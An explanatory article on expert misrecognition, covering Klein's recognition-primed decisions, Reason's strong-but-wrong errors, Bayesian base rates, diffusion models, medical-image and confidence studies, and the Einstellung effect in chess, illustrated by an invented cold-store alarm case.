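# Expert misrecognition: when an unusual situation looks like a familiar one

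## What is expert misrecognition?

People with long experience of a job often decide by recognition. A fire officer or a nurse notices a few features of a situation, recognizes what kind it is, and knows from that what to do. Expert misrecognition is the error an experienced person makes by taking an unusual situation for a familiar one and acting accordingly. Psychologists have looked for it in chess players and doctors, and accident investigators have looked for it in pilots. Whether it also affects people who supervise robots remotely is a newer question, and there is little evidence so far.

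An invented case shows how the error happens. A frozen-food warehouse keeps its main store at −20 °C. Ice builds up on the cooling coils, so nearly every night heaters come on for twenty minutes to melt it. The air warms by a few degrees during this defrost, which sets off the high-temperature alarm. The night technician silences it, the heaters go off, and the store cools down again. In her fifteen years there, she has silenced that alarm more than four thousand times.

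One night the alarm sounds at ten past two, about the usual hour, with the display at −16. She thinks "defrost" and silences it, but refrigerant is leaking from a cracked pipe. A small lamp on the panel, which lights during every defrost, is dark. She has not needed the lamp in years and does not look at it. By half past two the store should be cooling, but the display reads −13. She reasons that the humid day must have caused more ice than usual, and she waits. At ten to three the display reads −11. She walks out to the compressor and finds oil on the floor beneath the pipe.

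The technician is careful and has repaired leaks before. That night she met a look-alike case, an unusual case that shares its most visible features with a common one but needs a different response. The dark lamp and the temperature at half past two were discriminating cues, pieces of evidence that distinguish the look-alike case from the familiar one. But the base rate, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs before considering any evidence about the present case, favored a defrost. Her store had seen thousands of defrosts and only a handful of leaks.

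### Recognition and its built-in check

In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders choose between options, and met commanders who insisted that they never made decisions. The researchers asked them about their hardest fires and counted as a decision point any moment at which a novice could have acted differently. *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a summary by ShadowBox Training, a firm that trains people using Klein's approach, lists 134 such points. At 117 of them, the commander had recognised the situation and acted on that recognition. Most of the exceptions came from a single fire that lasted several days and was of a kind the crews had little experience of. Klein wrote in the original technical report, *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, that there was evidence of a commander weighing two or more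 options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases.

Klein named the process recognition-primed decision making. *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (Klein, 1995) describes how a person matches the present situation to a typical one, and the match brings with it the cues that matter, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and a typical action. For the technician, an alarm at about two o'clock brought to mind "defrost". She expected the store to be cooling by half past, wanted to get through the night's paperwork undisturbed, and pressed the silence button without comparing that action with any other. If a person has some doubt about the action, they imagine carrying it out, and adjust or drop it if it goes badly. This is a good test of the action but a weak test of the person's reading of the situation, because the imagined future starts from that same reading.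 If the technician had imagined waiting, she would have assumed a defrost and pictured the store cooling as expected.

The expectations that come with recognition are the better safeguard, because a wrong match tends to produce wrong predictions, and a failed prediction can reveal the mistake. In Klein's model, a person whose expectations are violated returns to diagnosis and looks for an account that fits the new evidence. *"Natural" Decision Making for Incident Commanders*, an article in the firefighters' trade publication Firehouse, also describes expectations as a check on whether the commander has sized up the fire correctly.

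Whether the person corrects the mistake depends on other conditions too. A defrost and a leak both warm the store for the first twenty minutes, so the temperature could not have violated any expectation in that time, however closely the technician watched it. An expectation also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong, and "it will come down eventually" is not. Finally, the person has to treat a failed expectation as evidence against their diagnosis. The technician noticed at half past two that the store was not cooling, but blamed the humid day. Klein found the same pattern in a few of the poor decisions he reviewed, where all the information was available but the decision maker explained away each clue in turn.

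The fireground figures come from commanders' own recollections, and they measure how commanders decided, not how often their first reading of the situation was right. They make it plausible that experienced people rely on recognition under pressure and so are exposed to this error, but they don't show how common the error is.

### Strong but wrong

The British psychologist James Reason arrived at the same process by classifying errors. In *Human Error* (1990), he traced the forms that errors take to two ways in which memory supplies an answer (summarised in Busse, 2002, *Cognitive Error Analysis in Accident and Incident Investigation in Safety-Critical Domains*). In similarity matching, the features of the present situation call up stored knowledge that resembles them. Frequency gambling occurs when the features are inconclusive, because they fit several patterns or because some are missing.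 The pattern that has served most often in that setting then comes to mind.

In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of a later book, Reason calls this habit adaptive, since a response that has often worked in a given setting is a sensible default when one is in doubt. The technician's gamble on "defrost" is right on practically every night of her career. But frequency determines which answer comes to mind, regardless of whether a wrong answer would waste ten minutes or ruin the entire stock.

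When the gamble fails, the expert makes what Reason called a "strong-but-wrong" error. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a page from a patient-safety course, explains the phrase as behaviour that fits past practice rather than present circumstances. "Strong" refers to the past record of the habit or rule, not to the evidence in the current case.

Many such errors come from applying a good rule to a situation it doesn't fit. Reason's example is a family doctor who, in the middle of a flu epidemic, sees a child with a fever and misses meningitis. Assuming that a feverish child has flu during an epidemic is a sound rule that has worked many times, but the doctor misses the signs that it does not apply to this child. The danger is greatest at what Reason called the first exception, the first time a person meets a case in which a well-tried rule fails. Until then the rule has always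 worked, and the person has no more specific rule to use instead. The technician had dealt with leaks, but never with one that began at the defrost hour. Afterwards she might well have a narrower rule, to check the pipes if the alarm sounds at two and the lamp is dark.

Reason sorted the evidence that a person faces at such a moment by its bearing on the rule:

- A **sign** satisfies one of the rule's conditions. The alarm at ten past two was a sign of a defrost.
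- A **countersign** indicates that the rule does not apply. The dark lamp was a countersign.
- A **nonsign** has no bearing on any rule the person holds, and is so much noise. A flickering tube light over the technician's desk would be one.

A countersign is similar to a discriminating cue. It is evidence against the rule in use, but it doesn't always distinguish between two particular situations, as a discriminating cue does. For example, a dark lamp rules out a defrost but doesn't by itself indicate a leak rather than an open door. In a look-alike case, the signs are plentiful and easy to see, while the countersigns are few or faint, and the person has to find them among more information than anyone can take in at once. At the first exception to a rule, the person may also mistake a countersign for a nonsign because that cue has never mattered before. If the technician had glanced at the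 lamp, she might have thought the bulb had burned out.

These categories are easier to apply to invented cases than to real ones. Busse tried them on a helicopter crash in England in October 1996 that killed all five people aboard. The pilot, climbing at night, lost sight of the ground, and the nose rose too slowly for him to feel it. His main attitude indicator showed the change, but it disagreed with the standby instrument, which he had probably not switched on. Busse initially treats the crash as a "first exception", because the pilot's senses and instruments had always agreed before. She then shows that information overload also fits the facts, because a cabin door had come open at a critical moment. The pilot had also gone more than four years without a formal test of his instrument flying, which suggests a lack of practice. A label such as "first exception" is therefore a hypothesis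 about what went on in someone's head, and an accident record may not contain enough evidence to test it.

### Errors that look similar from outside

Several other errors can look like expert misrecognition in a logbook. The easiest to distinguish is the slip, in which a person intends the right action but does another. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route that he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. Reason quotes him as telling the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." He was following an old routine while his mind was elsewhere, and had not looked at the bus and mistaken it for a single-decker. The technician, by contrast, did what she intended but misinterpreted the alarm.

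Reason draws the boundary a little differently. He counts it as a slip when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that spot. Under the definition used here, this is misrecognition, because the driver does what he intends but has misread the signal.

Expert misrecognition differs from lack of knowledge. Reason describes a junior doctor who gives the standard dose of a drug to a patient with kidney disease, unaware that such patients need a different one. No cue could have helped, because the doctor did not know what it would mean. In expert misrecognition, the person has the knowledge, but the situation doesn't bring it to mind. A rough test is to point out afterwards the cue that distinguishes the unusual situation from the familiar one. Someone who lacked the knowledge would need the cue explained, whereas the technician would have acted as soon as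 she was shown the dark lamp.

Inattention is harder to distinguish from misrecognition, because the technician did fail to look at the lamp. The difference is where the person's attention was. Aleph Naught's *Human Error* (2005), a blog post that reproduces tables from Reason's book, gives Reason's distinction: in slips, attention is on something other than the task, whereas in mistakes of problem solving it is on the problem. A tired inspector who skips the last gauge is inattentive. A person who thinks about the alarm, decides what it is and therefore sees no need to check the lamp has misrecognised the alarm. In practice the two mix, and the technician, with her delivery sheets in front of her, may have done a little of both.

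Expert misrecognition differs from deliberate risk-taking, in which a person knows there may be a danger and goes ahead anyway. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes how operators in the 1986 Chernobyl disaster knowingly departed from safe procedure to finish a test. The technician would have been taking a deliberate risk if she had thought "this could be a leak, but I'll chance it", because she would have read the situation correctly.

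### More often, sooner, or longer to correct

The claim that experts make this error can mean that they misread look-alike cases more often than novices do, that they reach the wrong reading sooner, or that they take longer to correct it. Evidence for one of these meanings does not support the others.

Suppose a trainee had been on duty in the cold store instead. He looks up the alarm in the manual, decides after six minutes that it is a defrost, and phones his supervisor at half past two, when the display reads −13. He and the technician each make the error once that night, but she made it within seconds and kept to it for forty minutes, so she was faster to make the error and slower to correct it. The trainee could just as easily have been the slower one to correct it. A veteran who knows to the minute when the store should start cooling has a specific expectation to check the temperature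 against, while a trainee who has no idea how long a defrost takes may wait until morning.

Of the claims about expert misrecognition, people most readily assume that experts misread look-alike cases more often than novices do. This claim also most needs a proper comparison, in which a study gives both groups the same cases and counts the wrong readings. Chess experiments on the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution that comes to mind first keeps a person from finding a better one, come close to this, but much other evidence does not. Klein reviewed 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. This is evidence against the general idea that experience makes people worse at decisions, but he included poor decisions of every kind and did not count how many look-alike cases the experienced and inexperienced people had each faced.

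A remark attributed to Reason can cause a similar confusion. According to JoHo, a publisher of student summaries, his book *A Life in Error* holds that the more skilled people are, the more likely their errors are to take the strong-but-wrong form. This is a claim about the share of errors, so experts can still make fewer strong-but-wrong errors than novices. Suppose that in 1,000 alarms a novice makes 100 errors, 30 of them strong-but-wrong, and a veteran makes 10 errors, 8 of them strong-but-wrong. The share is 80% for the veteran and 30% for the novice, but the novice makes nearly four times as many strong-but-wrong errors.

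Klein's model roughly predicts that experts will reach a reading sooner, whether it is right or wrong. The commanders he studied made about 80% of their decisions in under a minute. Speed does harm mainly when the cue that distinguishes the unusual situation from the familiar one comes late and the action is hard to undo. Silencing an alarm is easy to undo, so the technician still had a chance to correct the mistake at half past two.

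In Klein's theory, experienced people have sharper expectations and so get an earlier warning that they have misread a situation, whereas in Reason's they have stronger rules and so more reason to doubt the warning. Reason held, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and can pass unnoticed for long periods. The tables in Aleph Naught add that it often takes an outsider to catch them. These claims compare mistakes with slips, so they don't establish whether experts correct mistakes more slowly than novices. At the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey, operators took the water level in the outer ring of the reactor vessel for the level over the fuel, because the two are usually the same. According to JoHo's summary, an alarm sounded three minutes after the error, but the operators took thirty minutes to discover it. Investigators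 call it fixation when people fail to revise a reading as evidence against it accumulates. A closely related error, plan continuation bias, is carrying on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to call for another. Oyster Creek shows how long a trained crew can keep to a wrong reading, but without a novice crew for comparison, it cannot show that training made the delay longer.

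## Why can a familiar-looking case produce a fast and confident wrong answer?

The technician in the cold store expected a defrost, and a perfect reasoner in her place would have too. To tell whether she made a mistake or just had bad luck, we have to work out how likely a leak was, given what she could have seen. We can do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

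### What sound reasoning still gets wrong

Suppose that out of every 1,000 alarms, 950 have the familiar cause and 50 have an unusual one, and that a certain cue appears in 10% of the familiar cases and 50% of the unusual ones. The cue is five times as likely under the unusual cause, but it accompanies 95 familiar alarms and only 25 unusual ones. When someone notices the cue, the chance that the cause is unusual is therefore 25 in 120, or about 21%. That is about four times the original 5%, but the familiar cause is still almost four times as likely as the unusual one.

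The calculation is shorter in odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the cue by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the cue is under one cause than under the other:

odds of the unusual cause = (5 / 95) × 5 = 25 / 95

With these base rates, a single cue has to be 19 times as likely under the unusual cause as under the familiar one to make the two causes equally probable. Two independent cues that are each five times as likely under the unusual cause would also be enough, because together they multiply its odds by 25 and raise its probability to 57%.

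A person who has only the one cue, and always names the likelier cause, will answer "familiar" in all 1,000 cases. They will be right in 950 and wrong in the 50 unusual ones, and no other way of guessing from that cue would produce fewer errors. But anyone who looked only at those 50 cases would see someone who was wrong every time. Geoffrey Norman, who studies medical diagnosis, objects on similar grounds to calling doctors' errors biases. Helicopter crews near Washington's Reagan National Airport face similar odds, because few airliners land on runway 33.

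Sometimes it is better to act on the less likely cause. If the unusual cause has a 21% chance, a check is worth making when missing that cause would do more than 3.8 times as much harm as an unnecessary check. In the cold store, walking to the compressor takes five minutes, while a missed leak may ruin the whole stock. So a person can reasonably judge the familiar cause more likely and still make a bad decision by not checking.

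Other errors come from weighing the evidence wrongly, and better reasoning would prevent them. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on how people use advice from AI systems, describes a common one called base-rate neglect, the tendency to give base rates too little weight. Someone who ignored the base rate in the example above would put the odds of the unusual cause at five to one, or 83%, and would call out the repair crew far too often. Expert misrecognition is usually the opposite error, in which the person has a roughly correct base rate but gives the discriminating cue too little weight or misses it.

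The technician's lamp shows how much that can matter. Suppose she has met 4,000 defrosts and four leaks, so the odds of a leak before she looks at anything are 1 to 1,000. Suppose too that the bulb is out during one defrost in 1,000, while the lamp is always dark during a leak. A dark lamp is then 1,000 times more likely during a leak than during a defrost, so seeing it would have raised the odds of a leak to even. That is easily enough reason to check the compressor. The base rate made "defrost" a reasonable first guess, but it didn't justify keeping that guess without looking at the lamp.

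At half past two she made a different error, in effect counting her experience twice. Thousands of past defrosts had made a defrost likely before she read the display. She then used that same likelihood to interpret the display and blamed the humid day, so what she read did not weaken her belief.

### How evidence builds up to an answer

Bayes' rule describes what a person should conclude, but not how long they take or why they stop looking. Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the diffusion decision model, which Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. In this model, a person adds up noisy evidence moment by moment. The total fluctuates, with an overall drift in one direction, until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person gives the answer assigned to that boundary.

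*Comparing Eight Parameter Estimation Methods for the Ratcliff Diffusion Model*, a paper on fitting the model to data, sets out its main quantities:

- The **boundary separation**, *a*, is the distance between the boundaries. A cautious person has a larger *a* and needs more evidence before answering.
- The **drift rate**, *v*, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates.
- The **starting point**, *z*, lies somewhere between the boundaries. A person who expects one answer in advance starts nearer to its boundary.

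A fourth quantity, *s*, is the amount of random noise in the evidence. *Semantic influences on object detection* explains that researchers usually set *s* to 1 so that *v* can be read as a signal-to-noise ratio. Response time also includes the time to take in the picture and press the button, which *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* adds separately to the decision time. The calculations below leave out this extra time.

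Put the boundary for the unusual answer at 0 and the boundary for the familiar answer at *a*. Measure *z* from the unusual boundary, and let *v* be positive when the evidence favours the familiar answer. Then:

P(familiar answer) = (1 − exp(−2vz/s²)) / (1 − exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (aP − z) / v

In the second formula, *P* is the probability from the first. The total ends at *a* with probability *P* and otherwise at 0, so it finishes at *aP* on average. Its average net distance is therefore *aP* − *z*, and dividing that by the speed gives the average time. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) derives equivalent formulas with different letters. If the evidence favours neither side, *v* is zero and the chance of the familiar answer is *z*/*a*, which depends only on where the total starts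 between 0 and *a*.

Now take an invented case that really is unusual, such as the leak at the defrost hour, with *a* = 2 and *s* = 1. The expert has learned to expect the familiar answer and starts at 1.6, while the novice has no particular expectation and starts halfway, at 1. The expert also gets more information from each glance, with a drift of 2 compared with the novice's 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, not taken from an experiment, and other choices would give other percentages.

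| Situation | Start *z* | Drift *v* | Wrong ("familiar") answers | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, visible features mislead | 1.6 | 2 | 99.9% | 0.20 |
| Novice, visible features mislead | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Expert, discriminating cue seen | 1.6 | −2 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Novice, discriminating cue seen | 1 | −0.5 | 27% | 0.92 |

In the first two rows, each person sees only the features that the case shares with a familiar one. The expert is almost always wrong and answers in less than a quarter of the novice's time. In the last two rows, the person also sees the discriminating cue, and the drift changes sign. The expert is then wrong less often than the novice, despite starting much closer to the wrong answer. Both results come from the expert's skill at drawing information from a scene.

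An expert with a drift of 2 who started halfway, with no expectation, would still be wrong 98% of the time when the features misled, but would take 0.48 time units to answer. The misleading features therefore produce nearly all the errors, and the expectation cuts the answer time by more than half. Once the expert sees the cue, the expectation has a much larger effect on accuracy, raising the error rate from less than 2% to 20%.

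In the model, the expert who has seen the cue is also faster when wrong than when right. The formula from Srivastava and colleagues gives average times of 0.20 units for wrong answers and 0.70 for right ones. Wrong answers are quick because the total starts at 1.6, close to the wrong answer's threshold of 2. Either noise pushes it there early, or the drift carries it toward the right answer. For the novice, who starts halfway between the two thresholds, right and wrong answers take equally long.

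Being more careful helps an expert only if waiting brings evidence that tells the two situations apart. Suppose a more careful expert sets the boundaries twice as far apart but still starts four-fifths of the way to the familiar answer. If the expert has seen the cue, errors fall from 20% to 4%. If the expert has only the visible features to go on, the extra care makes the wrong answer more certain.

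Under Bayes' rule, the model's running total corresponds to odds. Suppose that on ordinary nights the expert's evidence drifts at 2 towards whichever answer is true. Each unit the total moves towards an answer then multiplies the odds on that answer by about 55. Starting at 1.6, which is 0.6 above the midpoint, means starting with odds of 11 to 1 on a defrost. The expert then needs further evidence of only 5 to 1 to settle on "defrost", but about 600 to 1 to settle on "leak". On an ordinary night, reaching the familiar boundary justifies odds of 55 to 1 on a defrost, or 98% confidence. In a look-alike case she reaches the same boundary by the same steps, and she cannot tell from the total that this night is different.

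This explanation covers only the first reading of a situation. The model suits decisions that take a few seconds at most, and it stops when the total reaches a boundary, so it cannot explain why the technician stuck with "defrost" for forty minutes.

### What pathologists and students do with the same cue

In the worked example, the expert differs from the novice in both drift and starting point. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2017) measured the two separately in *The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes*. They showed white blood cells one at a time to 37 students and 19 pathologists, who ranged from first-year trainees to faculty, and asked whether each was a blast cell, an abnormal cell associated with acute leukaemia. Three specialists had already classified the 300 images and rated their difficulty. All participants first completed the same training, and half the cells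 in the main task were blasts.

In some blocks of trials, a red dot appeared before half of the images. The dot meant the next cell was probably a blast, and participants knew it was right 65% of the time. The researchers chose a weak cue because they thought experts might ignore it while novices relied on it.

The pathologists were much better than the students at telling blasts from normal cells. The researchers measured this with discriminability, which compares how often a person says "blast" to real blasts and to normal cells, and is zero for someone who guesses. When accuracy was the goal, discriminability was 1.45 for the students, 2.22 for the less experienced pathologists and 2.73 for the more experienced ones. For a person who favors neither answer, a score of 1.45 corresponds to about 77% correct answers and 2.73 to about 91%.

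The dot biased the pathologists despite their expertise. In the fitted diffusion model, it moved the starting point slightly towards "blast" for both students and pathologists. Time pressure also affected the two groups alike. When they had one second to answer instead of five, they set their boundaries closer together and so answered on less evidence.

The finding on the dot is weaker than the one on discriminability. A simpler analysis, which ignores response times, showed only a marginal shift towards "blast" among the students and none among the pathologists. The average moved slightly the other way among the less experienced pathologists. The researchers had usable data from 18 pathologists, too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

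A shift towards "blast" is not an error in itself. If blasts and normal cells are equally common, a dot that is right 65% of the time makes the odds almost two to one in favour of the cell type it signals, and by Bayes' rule people should lean that way. But the experiment counts against the idea that trained people set expectations aside when they look at the evidence. It leaves open whether the expectations an expert builds up over years at work are stronger than those a red dot can create in half a second.

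Later experiments came closer to that question by changing how common blast cells were. Trueblood (2022), in *Behavioral Science Contributions to Medical Image Decision-making*, describes three of them, two with students and one with 19 laboratory professionals. When blasts were common, both students and professionals called more normal cells blasts. When blasts were rare, the students missed more of them. (The professionals did not take part in a rare-blast condition.)

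The students and professionals made similar errors for different reasons. To tell these reasons apart, Trueblood's team used an image-recognition network to estimate how much each cell looked like a blast, and used that estimate to set the drift for the image. Changing how common blasts were mainly moved the students' starting point, as if they had decided to say "blast" more often whatever they saw. In the professionals, it mainly changed the drift, so the same cell counted as stronger evidence of a blast when blasts were common.

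This complicates the worked example, which treated the expert's expectation only as a shift in the starting point. That shift matters less as evidence accumulates, but a bias in the drift adds a little to every piece of evidence, so its effect grows with the total and looking for longer does not remove it. If the professionals' result holds more widely, an expert's expectation changes how strongly the evidence seems to support an answer, as well as the starting point. The technician did something similar when she read −13 on the display as a sign of thick ice.

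Trueblood's second piece of evidence for the difference comes from pooling each person's answers with the same person's answers to cells that the network treats as similar. Pooling should cancel out random slips but not a consistent misreading. Pooling over seven similar cells raised students' accuracy from 69% to 74% in one condition and lowered the professionals' from 90% to 84%. Trueblood takes this as a sign that the professionals' errors are systematic. It may equally mean that they see differences between cells that the network treats as alike, since someone who is right nine times in ten has little to gain from pooling. A systematic bias should show most when 90% of cells were blasts, but in that condition pooling raised the professionals' accuracy by about a point.

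The evidence is mixed on whether experts' answers follow a change in the base rate more closely than novices' do, as they should if experts simply relied more on base rates. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, cut the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without announcing it. When participants got feedback after each answer, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to say "blast", but the professionals shifted less. Professionals who examined more than 1,000 blood samples a year shifted about as reliably as those who examined fewer than 500. *Hip fracture or not?*, a study of X-rays, found that when fractures were rare, experts became more reluctant to report one, as one would expect, while novices became more willing to. A comparison in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* found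 that radiologists and non-experts behaved alike, both missing more targets when targets were rare.

In the blood-cell study by Lyu and colleagues, neither group adjusted to the change at all without feedback. The professionals who began without feedback were also reluctant to say "blast" from the start, although half of the cells were blasts. The researchers suggest that these professionals were using a lower base rate from their clinical work, but do not know how common blasts are in that work. If they are right, an expert who moves to a new setting may keep using the old setting's base rate until someone points out their mistakes.

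### Where the confidence comes from

A person might give a wrong answer quickly and still feel unsure of it, but exemplar models of categorisation explain why a look-alike case can also bring certainty. In these models, a person stores the individual cases they have met, rather than a rule for what counts as a defrost, and classifies a new case by its similarity to all of them. The probability of an answer is the new case's summed similarity to remembered cases of that kind, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered cases.

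In the cold store example, suppose two cases that match on every feature have a similarity of 1, and each feature that differs halves it. Tonight's alarm matches each of the 4,000 remembered defrosts in hour, sound and temperature. The technician hasn't looked at the lamp, so it doesn't count, and the defrosts contribute 4,000. The four remembered leaks differ only in the hour they began, so each has a similarity of 0.5 and together they contribute 2. The share for "defrost" is 4,000 out of 4,002, or 99.95%.

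Looking at the lamp would not be enough, because the technician must also have learned that it matters more than the other features. If the lamp counts only as much as any other feature, a mismatch on it halves the defrosts' total similarity to 2,000 and leaves the leaks' at 2, so "defrost" still has 99.9%. If a mismatch on the lamp instead cuts similarity to one ten-thousandth, the defrosts contribute only 0.4, and their share falls to 17%. Exemplar models allow for such learning by giving each feature its own weight. Experience can therefore make the error more likely, by adding familiar cases, or less likely, by teaching which feature separates them from the unusual ones. Four thousand uneventful defrosts add many familiar cases but teach the technician almost nothing about which feature matters.

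The calculation also compares only the kinds of case a person remembers, so a kind they have never met gets no share. If something wholly new happens in the store that slightly resembles a defrost and hardly resembles a leak, "defrost" will still get nearly the whole share. In some versions of the theory, each remembered case that comes to mind also moves a running total one step towards the boundary for its kind, much as in the diffusion model. High similarity to one kind then makes that answer fast as well as likely, and a person who judges their certainty by how one-sided the memories were will be very sure of it.

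Memory experiments show that similarity alone can create this confidence. *Confidence and memory* describes two experiments in which people studied lists of words from a category, with the five most typical members left out. A list of birds, for example, might omit "robin". The participants then judged which words they had studied and how sure they were. In data from such experiments, people were more confident when they wrongly recognised a closely related missing word than when they correctly rejected it. Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reanalysed another data set and found mean confidence ratings of 64.8 for false recognitions and 58.2 for correct rejections. Correct recognitions of studied words scored higher than both, at 72.1.

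Koriat brought together 16 experiments on subjects including general knowledge, the lengths of lines, the positions of cities and memory for sentences. Each compared items that most people get right with items that tend to mislead. People were more confident when they were right on the first kind, but on the misleading items they were more confident when they were wrong, in all 16 experiments. One geography question was whether Toronto or Venice is farther north. Venice is, but what most people know about Canada and Italy suggests Toronto.

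In most of the experiments, Koriat identified the misleading items by looking at which ones people got wrong, which could make the argument circular. But the reversal also appeared in five experiments where the researchers had chosen the misleading items in advance, for instance by swapping a word in a studied sentence for one that fitted the same scene.

Koriat's explanation is that people cannot compare their answer with the truth, so they judge it by how well their reasons agree. His self-consistency model turns this into a calculation. A person draws a small number of cues from the scene or from memory, gives the answer that most of them favour, and feels confident to the extent that they are unanimous. If *p̂* is the share of cues that favour the chosen answer, then:

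confidence = 1 − √(p̂ (1 − p̂))

With five cues, a three-to-two majority gives a confidence of 0.51, four to one gives 0.60, and a unanimous five gives 1, whether or not the cues are right. In ordinary life this does little harm, because cues that agree are usually right. When Koriat picked pairs of European countries at random and asked which was larger in area or population, people were right nearly 80% of the time. Confidence is a good guide across many such cases, but it fails on the few where the cues agree on a wrong answer.

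Koriat (2011) found that in perceptual judgements, the more common a choice was, the faster and more confidently people made it, whether or not it was correct. Asking a colleague may not help if the colleague relies on the same cues. According to *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items*, group discussion of misleading questions makes the errors worse and the group more confident in them.

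The technician's cues were less independent than they seemed. The alarm sounds because the store is warm, and the display shows that same warmth, so together they provide only one piece of evidence. Someone who counts them as two reasons for "defrost" will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

None of these confidence experiments required years of professional experience. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022) tested the self-consistency model on experienced professionals in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*. They reanalysed the judgements of 102 radiologists reading mammograms and 13 specialists reading X-rays of the lower spine. Later examinations had established the correct diagnoses. Experts were more confident about a case when more of their colleagues agreed on it, whether or not the majority was right, even though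 they did not know their colleagues' judgements. Months later, they were also less likely to change their minds about cases with high agreement.

The pattern was clearest for the mammograms, because few of the spine images misled most of their readers. But every mammogram that the radiologists read twice came from a woman who remained free of cancer for at least two years, so the misleading cases were healthy breasts that most radiologists thought suspicious. The result shows that experts can be confidently wrong together when visible features mislead them, but not that they overlook rare dangers with the same confidence, which is the error that matters most in a cold store or a clinic.

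Litvinova and colleagues also point out that, under the model, taking in more of a scene can make people less accurate on misleading cases. Suppose each cue in such a case has only a 20% chance of favouring the right answer. A person who relies on a single cue will be right 20% of the time, while a person who draws five and follows the majority will be right only 6% of the time and will more consistently repeat the same wrong answer if the case comes up again. The extra cues improve accuracy on ordinary cases, but here they reduce the chance of being right by luck. The calculation assumes that both people are equally likely to draw a helpful cue. That would not hold for a technician who had learned to look at the lamp first, because she would need only that cue.

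## Does skill make chess players and other problem solvers less flexible?

In the diffusion-model example, the expert did better or worse than the novice depending on whether the discriminating cue was in view, but the numbers were invented. Psychologists have looked for real data by giving people problems that can be solved by a better method than the familiar one that comes to mind first. Missing the better method is called the Einstellung effect, after a German word for "attitude".

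### Water jugs

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with arithmetic problems about water. A person has three jugs, A, B and C, and must measure out an exact amount by filling them and pouring from one to another. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour from it into A once and into C twice, and keep what is left:

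127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's participants solved five problems in a row with one method of this kind. Then they tried problems such as measuring 18 units with jugs A, B and C, which hold 15, 39 and 3 units. The old method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but adding A and C is quicker (15 + 3 = 18). More than 80% of the participants missed the shorter method, according to *Inflexibility of Experts*, a 2008 study of chess players by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet that reviews the earlier work.

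Missing a shortcut does little harm when the long method gives the right answer, so Luchins added a problem that only the short method could solve. For example, with jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the old method leaves 42, while filling A and pouring off C leaves 25. Practice with the old method made people worse at this type of problem. On one such problem, 64% of the participants failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice problems.

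Luchins's participants had a habit but no expertise. Five similar problems had taught them a method but not its exceptions, whereas someone with years in a job has usually met some exceptions too. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* notes that a mental set, the readiness to try a familiar approach, can come from problems people met during an experiment or long before it. To study the effects of years of experience, researchers needed participants who had formed their habits before the experiment.

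### A familiar checkmate and a shorter one

Chess is well suited to studying this question because official ratings measure players' skill from their results against each other. In 1990, the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma tested two matched groups of six players. One group saw positions that contained a familiar good solution and a better, less familiar one, and chose the better one only 11% of the time. The other group saw nearly the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and chose the better one 69% of the time. But few of these players were very strong, and in a related experiment the only players who avoided the effect were a master and a grandmaster.

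Bilalić and colleagues followed this up with players from Britain and Bosnia. In their main position, White can force checkmate (an attack the king cannot escape) in two ways. The familiar way is the smothered mate, which takes five moves and which most young players learn. White gives up the queen next to the black king, a black rook has to capture it, and the rook then blocks the king's only way out while a knight delivers mate. The less familiar way begins with the same queen move, but White then moves the queen to the edge of the board and mates on move three.

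The control position was identical except that one black bishop stood where it guarded the square the knight needed. This made the smothered mate impossible, but the three-move mate still worked.

The researchers asked the stronger players to find the shortest way to win, gave them unlimited time and had them think aloud. Anyone who missed the short mate then saw the control position. A separate group of weaker players saw only the control position.

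| Skill level | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate, smothered mate available | Found the short mate, smothered mate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International Master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 1506 | 8 | – | 0% |

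Every Candidate Master missed a three-move mate when a smothered mate was also available, but they all found it once a bishop had been moved to rule out the smothered mate. To measure the effect, Bilalić and colleagues matched each group of experts who had the smothered mate available with a weaker group that did about as well without it: International Masters with Class A players, Masters with Class B players, and Candidate Masters with average players. The groups in each pair are about three standard deviations (600 rating points) apart, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

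The figure of three standard deviations is rough. The 13% for Class B is one player out of eight, and two groups that both scored zero would look equal however large the real difference between them was. The second experiment supports the figure better. In it, 36 new experts simply had to find the best move, as in a real game, in four positions of similar difficulty and a fifth, easier one. On the four harder positions, when a familiar good move was available, the top group of Grandmasters and International Masters found 92% of the best moves, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. When the familiar move was blocked, Class A players found 91%, Class B players 66% and average players 47%.

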